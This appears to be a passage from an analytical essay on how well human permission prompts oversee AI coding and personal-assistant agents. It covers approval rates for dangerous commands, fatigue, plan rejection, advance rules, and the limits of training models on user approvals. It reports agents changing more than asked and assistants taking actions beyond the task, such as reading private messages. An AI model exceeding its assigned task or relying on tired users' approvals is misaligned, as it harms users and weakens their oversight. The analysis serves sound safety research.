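With this many testers, chance could shift the figure by only about 2 percentage points either way. Uncertainty about how well the testers represent ordinary users matters more. They worked in an environment set up for the study, so a destructive command couldn't harm their own code. The break-even rule implies that someone who loses nothing from a failure should accept any chance of success. A tester could therefore approve a command they recognised as dangerous, while a developer with a year's work on the same computer would have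 more reason to refuse it.

The bias could also go the other way. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than people are at work. A study that cut testers' pay when they approved a damaging command might show which effect is stronger. Until then, the 13.6 per cent figure is only a rough guide to how other people would behave.

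The testers rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with fatigue and with Salerno and colleagues' survey, in which 34 per cent of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

Fatigue may explain only part of the drop. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading will reach the fiftieth sooner than someone who studies each one, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start. A fairer test would include only testers who go on to see well over 50 prompts, and choose at random whether each sees the dangerous command early or late.

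### Why users reject more plans than actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different systems show their users. Plans and file-change previews contain the most information, while the usual permission prompt, a raw command on a single line, contains much less.

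A plan also covers many actions at once. If users object to 3 per cent of actions, and a plan is acceptable only if all of its n steps are, they will reject a share of

1 − 0.97ⁿ

of plans. For 16 steps this comes to 39 per cent. Real plans vary in length and their steps aren't independent, but users could reject plans 13 times as often without examining any single step more closely.

Users may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A user may reject a safe plan because they have a simpler one in mind, which makes the answer closer to a preference between the two plans. Users also lose little by saying no, because the agent hasn't done any work yet.

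Developers' reasons for interrupting their agents support this reading. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, 54 per cent because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and 51 per cent because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34 per cent had done so over a risky or destructive command. The survey didn't measure how often each problem occurred, and dangerous commands may be rarer than misunderstandings.

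Anthropic's testers saw the dangerous command in a permission prompt, so the study doesn't show whether they would have caught it in a plan. Giving some testers the same command as a step in a plan would show whether people reviewing a plan are paying attention to danger or want a better plan.

### Rules set in advance

If people tire of prompts, an engineer might ask them once for general rules. Another 35 participants in Yan's study set such rules before the simulated day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information), they chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask first or could never act.

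The users with rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved 67 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40 per cent in the group without rules. Part of the gap arose because those who chose "never" no longer saw the prompts they would have rejected. But even if we count those blocked actions as rejections, 60 per cent of the actions beyond the task went ahead.

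It isn't clear why. People may have felt protected once they had set a rule, and so relaxed when a prompt appeared. The groups were also not fully comparable, because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules.

Yan scored whether the task required an action separately from whether the participant wanted it. The distinction matters most for a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but 88 per cent of the group without rules approved. They may well have wanted the call, in which case approving it was a mistake only by the standard of the assigned task. Fewer people would want the assistant to read their private messages, but 35 per cent approved that too.

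Permission also depends on what people believe the agent needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 200 people which personal data an assistant should share for various tasks. Participants shared data about 78 per cent of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38 per cent of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary. The parents at the ramp also based permission on their beliefs, and kept only a small safety margin.

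### What approvals would teach a model

Engineers could train a model to predict users' answers and then let it answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues built such a model for data sharing, and it matched users' decisions 85.1 per cent of the time. This figure measures agreement with the users, so a model with a perfect score would also share any data they shared by mistake.

The testers' results can illustrate the same problem for commands. The following example does not describe how Anthropic or any other company trains its models. It assumes that 1 per cent of prompts are dangerous, that users reject 13.6 per cent of those, and that they approve 97 per cent of all prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, the answers would be:

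| Action | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 864 | 136 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 96,136 | 2,864 | 99,000 |

A model that learned these answers perfectly would predict an 86.4 per cent chance that users approve a dangerous command and a 97.1 per cent chance that they approve a harmless one. If it allowed every command that users would probably approve, it would allow all the dangerous ones. Its accuracy in predicting users' answers would still be 97 per cent.

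As with the climbing robot, more answers of the same kind would not help, because they would only make the 86.4 per cent estimate more precise.

Users approve dangerous commands less often than harmless ones, so their answers contain some useful information. An engineer who set the cut-off at 90 per cent instead of 50 would block the dangerous commands and allow the rest. But choosing that cut-off requires known examples of dangerous commands, and the approvals don't identify them. The gap also narrows as users tire. If they reject only 5 per cent of dangerous commands, as the testers did late in their sessions, the chance of approval becomes 95 per cent for dangerous commands and about 97 per cent for harmless ones, and the cut-off has to fall between the two.

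Asking several people about each command would widen the gap, but it would also block more harmless commands. If five people answered independently and any one of them could block the command, they would stop about 52 per cent of dangerous commands and about 14 per cent of harmless ones. Real reviewers would do worse if they all overlooked the same commands.

Rejections would also be misleading, because most of them concern harmless actions. The share is 95 per cent in the example, and it would be more than 99 per cent if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous instead of one in 100. A model trained to avoid whatever users reject would mostly learn which approaches they dislike. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach, and not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

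Developers could ask users who click "reject" whether they feared damage or wanted the work done differently. The question would follow only 3 per cent of prompts. It would do nothing about the dangerous commands that users approve, because users who click "approve" would not be asked for a reason.
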